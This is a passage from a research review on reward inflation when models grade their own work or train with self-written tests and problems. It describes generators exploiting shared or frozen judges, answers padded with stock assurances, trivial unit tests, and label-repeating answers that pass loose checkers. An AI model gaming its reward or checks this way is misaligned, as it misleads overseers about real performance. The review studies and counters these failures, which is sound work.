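The starting score was 49.5, so even with the frozen semantic judge, the model lost about 15% of its performance. Chen and Pan use the term self-verifier capture only for cases like the first two rows, where the model's score for itself rises while outside measures fall. The control rows show that shared weights don't always cause this. With the denoising judge, the images lost variety but matched their prompts about as well as before.

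On GenEval, exploiting seems to account for most of the damage, since sharing added only 1.8 points to the loss. Rewriting plays a larger part on other measures. Chen and Pan tracked scores from a panel of three outside image scorers that predict human preferences (HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward). For each run, they subtracted the change in the panel's score from the change in the model's own score, both in standard deviations. The median gap was 2.31 with the frozen judge and 6.24 with the shared one. All five shared runs had larger gaps than all five frozen runs, a result that would have a 1 in 252 chance of occurring if sharing made no difference.

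A larger gap could still mean only that the generator had found more blind spots. To check the judge itself, Chen and Pan prepared 300 prompts before training, each with one latent that satisfied it and one that did not, and rescored these same pairs throughout training. They measured AUC, here the probability that the judge scores the good latent above the bad one, which would be 0.5 for random guessing. The frozen judge stayed at 0.812 because neither it nor the pairs changed. The shared judge fell to a median of 0.630 across five runs, which all finished between 0.610 and 0.669. It did worst on near misses, where its AUC was 0.585.

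The fall in AUC means that the judge became worse at telling good images from bad ones, not just more lenient. Adding the same amount to every score would have raised the reward but left the AUC unchanged. It also would not have affected GRPO's updates, because GRPO compares each answer only with others in its group.

The images still looked fine, but some details no longer matched the prompts. A cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer instead, and a white truck became a van. Three people compared outputs for 100 prompts without knowing which model had made which picture. A majority of them preferred the starting model's image as a match for the prompt in 70 cases, against 24 for the model trained with the frozen judge. For the shared judge, the count was 78 to 18. When asked only which picture was better rendered, they showed no detectable preference. A check for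 broken or distorted pictures would therefore have missed most of the damage.

### A frozen judge goes stale

Freezing the judge prevents rewriting by definition, but its scores still become less useful. Chen and Pan measured the Spearman correlation between the frozen judge's ranking of the generator's current images and the outside panel's ranking. It fell from 0.76 to 0.18 over the run, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

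The same judge, with its weights unchanged, kept an AUC of 0.812 on the fixed probe but ranked the new images poorly. A developer who tested it only on the original examples would have seen a steady score while the reward lost most of its usefulness. Part of the fall may be statistical, since training pushes images towards high scores and leaves the judge less variation to rank. The measurements don't separate that effect from real errors on unfamiliar images, but a weak ranking is bad for GRPO in either case.

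Chen and Pan tried to keep the judge up to date by updating it over five rounds of 2,000 steps each. After each round, the judge graded the generator's latest images, trained on its own grades, and was then frozen again for the next round. Its agreement with the panel recovered a little each time and then fell. The peak dropped from 0.50 after the first refresh to 0.19 after the fourth.

The new training examples came from the right images, but their labels contained the judge's existing mistakes. If the judge overrated pictures with the truck drawn as a van, those pictures entered the training set as good examples. Fresh answers help only if something outside the loop corrects their labels. Reddy M and Karmakar's code experiment, described earlier, is consistent with this, since refitting their reward model worked better with real test results than with labels from another model. Soft-SVeRL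 also trains on its own verdicts, but it mixes them with labelled examples, and its tests lasted only 100 steps.

### Locking the judge and checking one output in sixteen

Chen and Pan's fix has two parts, one for each kind of failure. To stop rewriting, they let the judge change along with the generator for the first 250 steps, then used a saved copy of the judge for the rest of training. To limit exploiting, they had the outside panel score about one image in sixteen and used the panel's score in place of the model's own.

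To test the first part, the experiment compared four ways of running the judge, including one that used a slowly updated average of the shared weights. The second column shows how much more the model's and panel's scores diverged than with a frozen judge.

| Judge's weights | Extra divergence | Loss of AUC | Change in panel score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared throughout | 3.42 | 0.18 | −1.19 |
| Slowly updated average | 1.96 | 0.12 | −0.83 |
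| Locked after 250 steps | 0.37 | 0.056 | −0.54 |
| Frozen from the start | −0.01 | 0 | −0.58 |

Locking the judge removed 89% of the extra divergence but did not return the panel's score to its starting level, because the generator could still exploit the locked copy. With a locked judge and no outside scores, the model's GenEval score fell from 49.5 to 44.9.

The case for the 250-step warm-up is weaker than the case for locking. Chen and Pan argue that a judge frozen at the start goes stale too quickly, but the last two rows show almost the same change in panel score, with overlapping ranges across seeds. The warm-up also made the judge somewhat worse at ranking. Freezing from the start is simpler and looks about as good on these measures.

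Outside scores helped considerably, but more of them were needed when the judge was free to change. With a locked judge, having the panel score one image in 64 reduced the fall in its score from 0.54 to 0.36, and one in 16 reduced it to 0.03. With a shared judge, the fall was still 0.27 when the panel scored one in four.

Chen and Pan tested whether a developer could get the same protection without outside scores by penalising the generator for moving away from the starting model. They tried seven penalty strengths with five runs each, and no run both kept the panel's score near its starting level and achieved the target gain in self-reward. The generator still exploited the judge when the penalty was weak, and strong penalties blocked learning. This is partly because the images that exploited the judge were well within the range of what the original model might have drawn, so a penalty on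 strange outputs could not single them out. All 35 runs used a shared judge, so the experiment doesn't show how a penalty would work with a locked one.

The full method also chooses which images to send to the panel. After the lock, the live weights of the model can still grade images, although their grades no longer count as reward. The controller compares the two grades for each image:

$$h = (\text{score from the live weights}) - (\text{score from the locked copy})$$

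A large positive $h$ means that the drifting grader now overrates the image. When these gaps are large compared with recent ones, the panel scores the three images with the highest $h$ in the group of twelve. This happens on about a quarter of the steps, so the panel scores one image in sixteen on average. The controller also fits a straight line to the panel's corrections as a function of $h$. It updates the line with the three new corrections, gives older ones steadily less weight, and uses the line to adjust the other nine scores.

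Chen and Pan also added different amounts of noise to each finished latent and had the locked judge score all the versions, so an image scored well only if it stayed recognisable under noise. The next table gives the results on Scale-RAE. DPG-Bench is a second benchmark, with longer prompts and scores out of 100.

| Training set-up | Images scored from outside | GenEval | DPG-Bench | Seconds per step |
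|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | 49.5 | 76.9 | |
| Locked judge only | none | 44.9 | 74.5 | 2.51 |
| Locked judge and outside scores | 1 in 16 | 54.4 | 78.3 | 2.64 |
| The same, scored at several noise levels | 1 in 16 | 58.5 | 80.5 | 2.88 |
| The same, with images chosen by the controller | 1 in 16 | 60.2 | 81.3 | 2.91 |
| Outside panel only | all | 51.5 | 77.8 | 7.43 |
| Separate vision-language judge only | all | 56.0 | 79.0 | 10.38 |

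The outside scores turned a loss of 4.6 GenEval points into a gain of 4.9 and added almost no time. The complete method also beat a separate 7-billion-parameter judge that graded every image. Its lead was smaller on Show-o2, a different generator with about 1.5 billion parameters, where it scored 79.2 on GenEval and the separate judge scored 76.8.

More outside scoring was not always better. When the panel scored every image, GenEval reached only 51.5, although the panel's score rose far more than under any other method. The panel is a set of frozen learned judges, and the generator seems to have exploited it too. When the panel scored only a sixteenth of the images, it corrected the model's judge without becoming the main target of training.

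### What carries over to text

Chen and Pan argue only that locking and the controller remain well-defined in a unified model that generates one token at a time, as language models do, because both need just one score per output. Scoring at several noise levels would not carry over directly, since text has no continuous latent to blur. They suggest scoring partial answers instead, but they tested none of this on text. On images, the measured gain was smaller without the noise levels, from 49.5 to 54.4.

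In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. After each solution, they asked the same model "Is the answer correct?" and based the reward on its probability of saying "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a model trained with the answer key. A model can evidently learn a lot from its own grades when they are right often enough.

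With further training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward continued to rise. The solutions filled up with stock assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and repeated the final answer many times. Averaging the verdicts of four different models produced the same collapse. Showing the grader the correct answer on 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and with 1% it slipped only slightly. This is close to Chen and Pan's use of sparse outside scores, and it worked without locking the grader. GSM8K has exact answers, but for an essay or a complicated instruction, the developer would need some other trustworthy source for that 1%.

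Rentschler and Roberts also compared a grader that changed with the generator to one frozen at the start, and found little difference in accuracy. This seems to conflict with the image results. It may be because they judged the graders by how well the generator learned, and a grader can lose some of its ranking ability before the loss is visible in the generator's accuracy. It may also be because the model soon solved most of the problems, which left few wrong answers for a lenient grader to approve.

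Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, makes that second idea precise. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are correct. The gap between the share that the grader accepts and the share that are correct is

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\times\text{FP rate} - a\times\text{FN rate} \le 1-a$$

A model with 90% accuracy can therefore overstate its performance by at most 10 percentage points, while one with 20% accuracy can overstate it by up to 80. This limit protects a model only while its accuracy stays high, and the long training run by Rentschler and Roberts shows that accuracy can fall.

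Zhou tested the case where accuracy is low by making Qwen3 models answer GSM8K problems without writing out their reasoning. A 4-billion-parameter model graded its own answers, then trained with direct preference optimization (not GRPO) to prefer those it had accepted over those it had rejected. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When the model could reason step by step, the gap between its acceptance rate and its accuracy was around 10 points.

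Much of this came from the generator exploiting the grader. Zhou had a frozen copy of the original grader score wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. The same happened with models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. Graders from other model families also accepted more of the later wrong answers, with Llama's acceptance rate rising from 48% to 57% and Gemma's from 76% to 92%. These answers were shorter and tidier but contained bad arithmetic, so the generator had not merely learned to add confident phrases. The starting grader also mattered, since scores inflated less when Zhou repeated the experiment with a Llama model that initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers.

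In a control run, Zhou based the reward on the answer key instead of the model's own verdicts. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between the grader's scores and the truth changed by less than 1 point. The same weights still generated and graded the answers, and training still changed them, but the grading did not become noticeably more lenient. In this setting, the inflation came from using the model's own verdicts as the reward.

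Other work deliberately trains the model to grade. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) rewarded a model for judging solutions correctly, using a rule-based check against reference answers to score each judgement. This improved the model's own solutions even when it wasn't trained to write them. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar phase for a large reasoning model, which grades its own attempts when the generator stops improving, with more weight on hard cases. Because grading is easier than solving and usually earns more reward, the developers tied grading's influence on training to the quality of the attempts, to discourage shortcuts. They report faster training and better answers.

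So sharing weights can help when the labels are sound. It is harder to say whether rewriting does as much harm in language models as it did in Chen and Pan's image generators. The best candidate for such harm is the 19-point fall in the unrepaired Soft-SVeRL run, but that run had no fixed probe and no matching run with a frozen judge. Both would be easy to add. For the probe, a developer could save a few hundred pairs of good and bad answers before training and have the model grade them again at every checkpoint.

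## How can two roles trained together make checking too easy?

Joint training can inflate the reward even when the grading stays as strict as before. In some designs, one role writes the tests or problems, and it can learn to write ones that are easy to get full marks on.

### Tests that every program passes

Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts a list, and a model writes the unit test "given [5], return [5]". The test is accurate, but a program that returns its input unchanged also passes it. If the test writer earns a reward whenever a program passes, it can't earn more with any other test. If the program writer also earns its reward by passing such tests, both roles can earn full reward even though no program sorts anything and the computer runs every test correctly.

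*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called CURE, whose reward for test writers avoids this. A single model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem. CURE then runs every program on all the generated tests and on the ground-truth tests that come with the problem, which the developers trust.

The reward comes from a common way of using generated tests, which is to keep the program that passes the most of them. This works if right programs tend to pass more tests than wrong ones. Take one right program, one wrong program and one generated test. Score the test +1 if only the right program passes, −1 if only the wrong one passes, and 0 if they tie. The average score depends on three probabilities:

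- $p_u$ is the chance that the test is accurate, meaning that its expected output is right.
- $p_{01}$ is the chance that the wrong program passes an accurate test.
- $p_{00}$ is the chance that the wrong program passes an inaccurate test.

The first subscript refers to the program and the second to the test, with 0 for wrong and 1 for right. Wang and colleagues assume that a right program always passes an accurate test and always fails an inaccurate one. The right program therefore wins when the test is accurate and the wrong program fails it, which has probability $p_u(1-p_{01})$. The wrong program wins when the test is inaccurate and the wrong program happens to match it, which has probability $(1-p_u)p_{00}$. The average score is the difference:

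$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)p_{00}$$

The one-item sorting test is certainly accurate, so $p_u = 1$. If every wrong program passes it, $p_{01} = 1$ and $\mu = 1 \times 0 - 0 = 0$. The test earns nothing, although a reward for passing programs would have given it the maximum. For a more useful test writer, with $p_u = 0.9$, $p_{01} = 0.2$ and $p_{00} = 0.3$,

$$\mu = 0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.69$$

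If $\mu$ is positive and the tests are independent, the right program passes more of $m$ tests than the wrong one with probability at least $1 - e^{-\mu^2 m/8}$. At $\mu = 0.69$, this bound is about 61% with 16 tests and 98% with 64. The true probabilities are usually higher.

During training, CURE estimates this quantity for each test from the table of results. It counts a program as correct if it passes all the ground-truth tests. If every correct program passes a test, the test earns one point for each wrong program that fails it. Otherwise, the test loses one point for each wrong program that passes it. Here is an invented case with 6 correct programs and 10 wrong ones.

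| Generated test | Right programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but trivial | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Accurate and demanding | 6 | 2 | +8 |
| Inaccurate, matched by some wrong programs | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Inaccurate, matched by no program | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trivial test earns zero instead of a penalty. Because advantages are relative, training discourages it only when other tests for the same problem earn more. If all 16 tests are trivial, they all earn zero and training doesn't push the model to write harder ones. Training would also reward bad tests on hard problems, unless the code skips problems where every sampled program is wrong. On those problems, the highest score goes to a test that every program fails, even if the test's expected output is wrong.

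Wang and colleagues compared CURE's reward with a simpler one that gives 1 if all the correct programs pass and 0 otherwise. After 100 training steps with a 14-billion-parameter model, wrong programs passed 42.2% of accurate tests under the simple reward and 36.5% under CURE's. For inaccurate tests, the figures were 14.7% and 9.1%. The simple reward produced weaker tests, but they were far from the extreme in which every program passes every test.

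CURE raised the accuracy of the generated tests by 37.8 percentage points and the accuracy of the programs by 5.3, averaged over five benchmarks and two model sizes. The gain in test accuracy is weak evidence against trivial tests, since a trivial test counts as accurate. A better measure is the accuracy of programs selected from 16 candidates using the generated tests, because the tests can help with selection only if wrong programs fail some of them. This accuracy rose by 9.0 points, although part of the gain would come from the better programs.

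### Paying a test for information

In *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, Nunez and Najafirad (2026) call the drift towards trivial tests "permissiveness collapse". They blame rewards based on which programs a test accepts instead of how much the test reveals about whether a program is correct. Unlike always-yes collapse, this drift can happen without the grader becoming more lenient.

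Their method, CoVer, also trains one model to write both programs and tests. It rewards a test by its mutual information with correctness, which measures how much the test's result reduces uncertainty about the quality of a program. Let $e$ be the result, pass or fail, and let $v$ be the share of ground-truth tests that a program passes. Then

$$I = \sum_{e,v} P(e,v)\,\log\frac{P(e,v)}{P(e)\,P(v)}$$

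where the probabilities are frequencies among the 16 sampled programs. If every program passes, the result reveals nothing and $I = 0$. Mutual information ignores direction, so a test that only bad programs pass would also score highly. CoVer therefore pays nothing unless better programs are more likely to pass.

Scoring each program by the share of ground-truth tests it passes, instead of labeling it right or wrong, helps early in training. Almost no program passes every test at that stage, so nearly all would be labeled wrong. With these scores, a test can still earn a reward by separating a program that passes six of seven ground-truth tests from one that passes two.

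In one example from training, the problem was to count the sequences of $N$ positive integers whose product is $M$. Eight of the 16 programs were right. Two of the tests were both accurate but earned different rewards. All eight correct programs and one wrong program passed the test with $N=3$ and $M=12$, which earned a reward of 0.685. All 16 programs passed the test with $N=1$ and $M=1$, which earned 0.

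The first score also shows a weakness in the estimate. With natural logarithms, 0.685 is the highest any test could score by splitting 16 programs into nine and seven. The wrong program that passed barely lowered the test's score, since a perfect split of eight and eight would score only 0.693. If the formula had treated programs as simply right or wrong, the test would have scored 0.497. The programs' graded scores hide the mistake because no failing program had the same score as the wrong one that passed. If all 16 programs had different scores, any test would get the maximum for its split as long as the programs that passed were even slightly better on average. Nunez and Najafirad argue that the estimate needs no correction for small samples, but with 16 programs spread over many possible scores, a correction might well help.

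CoVer also reduces repetition among tests. A model that samples many tests tends to write near-copies, and ten copies of a test provide no more evidence than one. In a problem based on the Fibonacci sequence, one test checked the third term and another checked the fourth, but the same two programs failed both. CoVer samples 32 tests per problem and keeps 16. It first discards tests that are invalid, share an input with another test, or have the same pattern of passes and failures as another test. This raised the average score on five programming benchmarks from 34.27% to 35.94%.

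The next table shows how the same 7-billion-parameter model scored on those benchmarks with parts of the method removed. Each figure is the percentage of problems solved in one attempt.

| Training | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 30.18 |
| Writing programs only | 33.51 |
| Tests earn a simple pass-based reward | 33.91 |
| Tests earn the information reward, with programs marked only right or wrong | 34.75 |
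| Full CoVer | 35.94 |

A second complete run of CoVer scored 35.33%, so gaps of about half a point may be noise. With a 14-billion-parameter model, CoVer raised the average from 35.82% to 42.90%. The published CURE models scored 34.52% at the smaller size and 42.14% at the larger. CoVer's lead is small, and the evaluations differed, since Wang and colleagues averaged 16 runs while Nunez and Najafirad had the model pick its most likely word at each step.

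Nunez and Najafirad define the simple reward in two ways, as a reward given when all the correct programs pass and as the share of all programs that pass. Trivial tests earn the maximum under both definitions. Yet the model learned to program about as well as it did without writing tests at all, probably because both CURE and CoVer reward programs based on ground-truth tests. Bad generated tests can inflate the test writer's reward and waste computing time, but they can't earn a bad program any credit. These experiments therefore show how a reward rule can produce weak tests, but not how a generator and a verifier inflate each other's scores.

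Generated tests also miss bugs after successful training. On new problems, 86.8% of the programs that passed all 16 CoVer tests were correct, compared with 4.2% of those that passed three or fewer. In one case, a program that was supposed to copy one list to another instead made both names refer to the same list, so later changes to one altered the other. To expose this bug, a test must copy a list, change one of the two, and then query the other. None of the 16 tests did this, and the program passed them all but failed four of the eight ground-truth tests.

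CoVer needs at least one ground-truth test for every training problem. Nunez and Najafirad leave a version without such tests to future work, and expect it would have to overcome both permissiveness collapse and mistakes that the two roles share. Other designs, covered in a later section, reward test writers for tests that programs fail.

### Answers that are easy to grade

A generator can also make checking easy by writing answers whose faults are obvious. *V1* describes this problem in a 4-billion-parameter model that writes programs and then compares them in pairs. As the verifier, the model gives each program a score $v$ between 0 and 1. Ground-truth tests show whether the program is right ($y=1$) or wrong ($y=0$). The verifier receives a reward of $1-|v-y|$ for each program if $v$ is within 0.2 of $y$, and nothing otherwise. Its reward for a pair is the average of the rewards for the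 two programs.

The 0.2 limit addresses what *V1* calls the Safe Bet Collapse, in which the verifier gives every program a middling score. Without the limit, a score of 0.5 would always earn 0.5. The temptation is weaker than it sounds, though. If the verifier thinks a program is right with probability $q$, its expected reward without the limit is

$$qv + (1-q)(1-v)$$

This is linear in $v$, so the best score is 1 when $q$ is above one half and 0 when it is below. A score of 0.5 does as well on average only when $q$ is exactly one half, where its reward varies less. The limit removes that advantage, because a score of 0.5 then gets no reward, while a guess of 0 or 1 still gets some on average.

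The Empty Solution Loop mentioned earlier can start when the verifier trains on pairs of wrong programs, because it earns the full reward of 1 by scoring two blank programs at 0. The generator earns nothing for them, but training maximises the sum of its reward and $\lambda$ times the verifier's reward, where $\lambda$ sets the importance of verification. If the generator normally solves a share $a$ of problems and the verifier earns $r$ on average, then blank programs give a higher total when

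$$a < \lambda(1-r)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $r = 0.7$, blanks give a higher total on problems that the generator solves less than 30% of the time. This inequality is this report's own simplification, and actual updates follow the total less directly. The verifier's reward reinforces only its verdicts, so the generator would drift towards blanks mainly through the shared weights. When every program in a group fails, the generator's advantages are all zero, so little would oppose that drift on hard problems.

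To block the loop, *V1* trains the verifier only on pairs with at least one right program, so a group of blanks gives it no reward. This rule also makes permissiveness somewhat more rewarding, because at least half of the programs the verifier sees are now right. A verifier that approved everything would earn at least 0.5 per pair, whereas it would earn nothing on pairs of wrong programs.

The main text of *V1* explains both failures but shows no run in which either happened, so it's unclear how common they are. With the safeguards in place, joint training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt by 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points over training on programs alone, with the same number of samples per problem. The generator's reward came only from ground-truth tests, as in CURE and CoVer.

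### Designs that retrain the checker on outside labels

*RL Tango* (2025) alternates between training a generator and a separate verifier on mathematics problems. The generator writes a solution in steps, and the verifier marks each step as correct or incorrect before giving an overall verdict. Reference answers are used to reward the generator for reaching the right answer and the verifier for an overall verdict that matches whether the answer was right.

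Early on, this verifier collapsed to rejecting everything. If 90 of 100 solutions are wrong, a verifier that always answers "incorrect" is right 90% of the time. To counter this, *RL Tango* weights each solution by one over the square root of the number in its class. In this example, each correct solution counts three times as much as each wrong one, but the wrong solutions still carry three times as much total weight, so the weighting only reduces the imbalance.

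The verifier's judgements of individual steps also affect the generator's reward, but they aren't checked against outside labels. In a solution with $K$ steps, each approved step adds $1/K$ to the reward and each rejected step subtracts $1/K$. A wrong solution with every step approved therefore earns 1, which equals the reward for a right answer before the two are weighted and combined. This could allow collusion, because the verifier isn't rewarded for judging the steps correctly. *RL Tango* relies partly on the randomness of the verifier's written judgements to prevent reward hacking, but randomness wouldn't remove a systematic error.

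The reported results show no sign that this happened. Adding the trained verifier improved scores on five competition mathematics benchmarks by 25.5% on average, compared with training on final answers alone. The verifier also did well on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the faulty step in a solution.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model alongside the generator and lets it determine the generator's reward. The reward model scores each response using the problem and a reference answer. After each round, it trains on pairs of right and wrong responses. A rule-based checker picks the right response from the generator's output. Another language model rewrites that response to reach a wrong answer, and the rule-based checker confirms that the new answer is wrong.

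This method takes advantage of how rule-based checkers fail. In a preliminary test, the rule accepted 360 responses, of which 345 (96%) were right, but it missed 204 of the 549 right responses. Its approvals are therefore good labels for right answers, but its rejections are much less reliable, so Hong and colleagues manufacture wrong responses instead of using the ones the rule rejects.

The loss function for the reward model depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair:

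$$L = -\log \sigma\big(R(\text{right}) - R(\text{wrong})\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the difference unchanged, so the reward model can improve only by separating the responses further, not by scoring them all more leniently.

If the generator discovers a phrase that fools the reward model, the manufactured wrong responses may never contain that phrase in the way the generator uses it, because another model produces them by rewriting right solutions. Hong and colleagues report that Cooper reduces reward hacking, with an average accuracy gain of 0.54% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The gain is small, but preventing a collapse could matter more.

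| Design | What the second role does | Outside labels for it | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (CURE) | Writes tests | Ground-truth tests | Ground-truth tests |
| Nunez and Najafirad (CoVer) | Writes tests | Ground-truth tests | Ground-truth tests |
| *V1* | Scores pairs of programs | Ground-truth tests | Ground-truth tests |
| *RL Tango* | Judges steps and the final answer | Reference answers | Reference answers and step judgements |
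| Hong and colleagues (Cooper) | Scores responses | Reference answers, checked by a rule | The second role's scores |

### When a model writes its own problems

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the outside labels are partly or wholly removed from the rewards. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in two roles. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and the solver predicts what the program will print.

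One version of the solver's reward compares each prediction with the program's actual output. The other rewards agreement among the solver's answers. The solver makes 16 attempts at each problem, and if $k$ of them give the same answer, each of those receives $k/16$. If 12 attempts give the answer 7 and four give 9, each 7 receives 0.75 and each 9 receives 0.25, regardless of which is correct. If all 16 agree, each receives 1. Because this formula is fixed, any inflation in the reward has to come from the problems and the answers.

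The proposer's reward is 1 minus the share of eight fresh attempts that succeed, so it is higher when the problems are harder. One version judges success by the program's true output, while the other uses the output the proposer claimed.

A filter admits a problem to the training pool only if its program works and prints the same thing both times a computer runs it. When the filter is off, any response in a readable format gets in.

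Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a toy language with 15 operators, such as addition and maximum. A Python program's output may vary between runs, but a toy-language expression that returns anything always returns the same integer. The last two columns show the share of test problems solved after training.

| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Filter | Python | Toy language |
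|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| (before training) | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

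In Python, all three runs with the filter learned and all four without it collapsed. For the solvers that trained on agreement, Pu and colleagues subtracted the share of correct answers from the agreement reward. Without the filter, this gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, meaning that agreement was nearly perfect and almost none of the answers were right. GRPO then has nothing left to learn from, so the model stays stuck. With the filter, the gap stayed near zero even when neither role's reward used the true output. A plausible reason is that when a problem has one definite answer, independent attempts are most likely to agree on the right one.

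The solvers rewarded for true outputs failed in a different way. Without the filter, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on things like the random order of a set or the way Python displays decimals. The recorded output was then partly arbitrary, so a solver could not learn to predict it.

### A truth-checked proposer and a faster collapse

Checking the proposer against the truth made things worse in Python when the solver trained on agreement and the filter was off, because the solver reached the false consensus in fewer steps. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. Their explanation is that a truth-checked proposer writes cleaner, better-structured programs, which make it easier for the solver's attempts to agree, so agreement rises faster whether or not the answers are right.

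The evidence for this is the speed of the Python runs, since both finished near zero. The final scores in the toy language are evidence against it, at 0.38 for the truth-checked proposer and 0.18 for the unchecked one. The table gives only one result per configuration, so it's hard to know how much of either difference would appear again in a repeat run.

### Does the filter matter more than the reward?

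Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter keeps training stable whatever the reward, and that no reward is enough without it. The Python results fit this, but the results in the toy language don't. Solvers rewarded for true outputs in that language did not collapse without the filter, finishing at 0.50 and 0.58, close to the starting score of 0.53.

The worst run scored 0.18. Its proposer used claimed outputs, its solver trained on agreement, and its filter was off. Turning on the filter alone raised the score to 0.60, and switching only the solver's reward to true outputs raised it to 0.58. With 150 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference between these two results is within noise. The evidence that the filter produced actual learning here is also weak, since 0.60 is less than two standard errors above the starting score.

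Pu and colleagues answer that the toy language cannot produce an ambiguous output, so it already does what the filter is meant to do. That seems right, but it supports a narrower claim than theirs. A solver rewarded for true answers needs problems with stable answers, which either the filter or the language can provide, but a solver rewarded for agreement needed the filter in both settings.

The researchers also tested how strict the filter has to be by letting through a fixed share of the programs it would have rejected. They used the agreement reward and the proposer's claimed outputs. When 5% of these programs got through, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on similar test problems barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. At 20% the test accuracy was still 0.651, but at 40% it fell to 0.004. The collapse did not show up in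 a broader average over several kinds of test problem, which was 0.329 at 40%, slightly above its starting value of 0.313.

If the filter is treated as a verifier of problems, a 40% leak gives it a Youden's index of 0.6, well above the threshold of zero that Rad and colleagues derived. Pu and colleagues take this to mean that training on self-generated problems tolerates less noise, because bad problems also influence what the proposer writes next. The comparison is loose, since Rad and colleagues' index measures errors in grading answers, and the filter's index measures errors in admitting problems.

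Another run makes the exact thresholds doubtful. Its filter was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. By step 450, test accuracy had fallen to 0.420, compared with 0.674 for a run with no leak. Yet the run that leaked 5% from the start finished at 0.668. The same leak seems unlikely to do more harm when it starts later, so the difference may reflect variation between runs.

Strictness can also leave the solver with too few new problems. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems entered the pool, and progress stalled once the solver had exhausted the older ones. Letting in more bad programs did not help, and Pu and colleagues suggest adding problems from outside.

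Even the runs with no true outputs in either reward relied on outside information, because the filter had to execute every program. This established that an answer existed, although the solver never received it. Essay questions and open-ended requests have no program to run twice, so a developer would need another way to tell which questions have a definite answer.

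## How can a stricter checker reveal inflated reward?

In the self-play experiments, Pu and colleagues could tell that agreement had diverged from accuracy because they could run every program. In most training runs, an exact check doesn't exist or is impractical to use on every answer. A developer can still rescore a sample of the answers with a second checker that is harder to fool. This is a form of differential testing, which software engineers use to find bugs by running two programs on the same inputs and looking for differences in their outputs.

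### Scoring the same answers twice

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose the stricter checker before training and keep its scores out of the reward, so that the generator gets no practice at fooling it.
2. At each checkpoint, have the generator answer a fixed set of prompts, and score every answer with both checkers.
3. Take the answers that the training verifier accepted and calculate the share that the stricter checker rejects. This share is the disagreement rate.
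4. Read some of the disputed answers to find out which checker was wrong.

The fourth step is necessary because the stricter checker makes mistakes too. Suppose the training verifier accepts 800 answers, of which 120 are wrong, so the true inflation is 15%. The stricter checker rejects 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the 680 correct ones.

| | Stricter checker rejects | Stricter checker accepts | Total |
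|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Correct answers | 34 | 646 | 680 |
| All accepted answers | 142 | 658 | 800 |

The disagreement rate is 142/800, or 17.75%, which overstates the inflation. To correct it, let $w$ be the share of accepted answers that are wrong, $t$ the share of those wrong answers that the stricter checker rejects, and $f$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The disagreement rate $d$ is then

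$$d = tw + f(1-w), \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \frac{d-f}{t-f}$$

In the example, $w = (0.1775 - 0.05)/(0.90 - 0.05) = 0.15$, which is the true figure. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The formula inverts the model of verifier errors that Gupta and Joshi use, and its denominator is Youden's index for the stricter checker on these answers.

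The estimate's accuracy depends on how accurately the two error rates are known. If the developer assumed $f$ was 2%, the estimate would be 17.9%, and at 10% it would be 9.7%. Even if both rates are known exactly, sampling 800 answers leaves an uncertainty of about 3 percentage points either way.

Changes between checkpoints are easier to estimate. If $t$ and $f$ stay the same, subtracting one estimate from the other cancels $f$, and a rise of 8.5 points in disagreement means a rise of 10 points in wrong answers. But the error rates may change because the generator's answers change.

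### A list of labels that passes as a rule

Logic puzzles are unusually well suited to a stricter checker. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explains which trains go east. In their smallest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. A model could also answer that train0 goes east and train1 goes west, which only repeats the labels.

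The loose checker tests whether an answer gives every train in the puzzle the right direction, so it accepts both. Isomorphic Perturbation Testing then checks the same answer against a copy of the puzzle with the trains renamed. In this copy, train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, but the colours and directions stay the same.

| Answer | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| A train goes east if it has a red car | Pass | Pass |
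| train0 goes east and train1 goes west | Pass | Fail |

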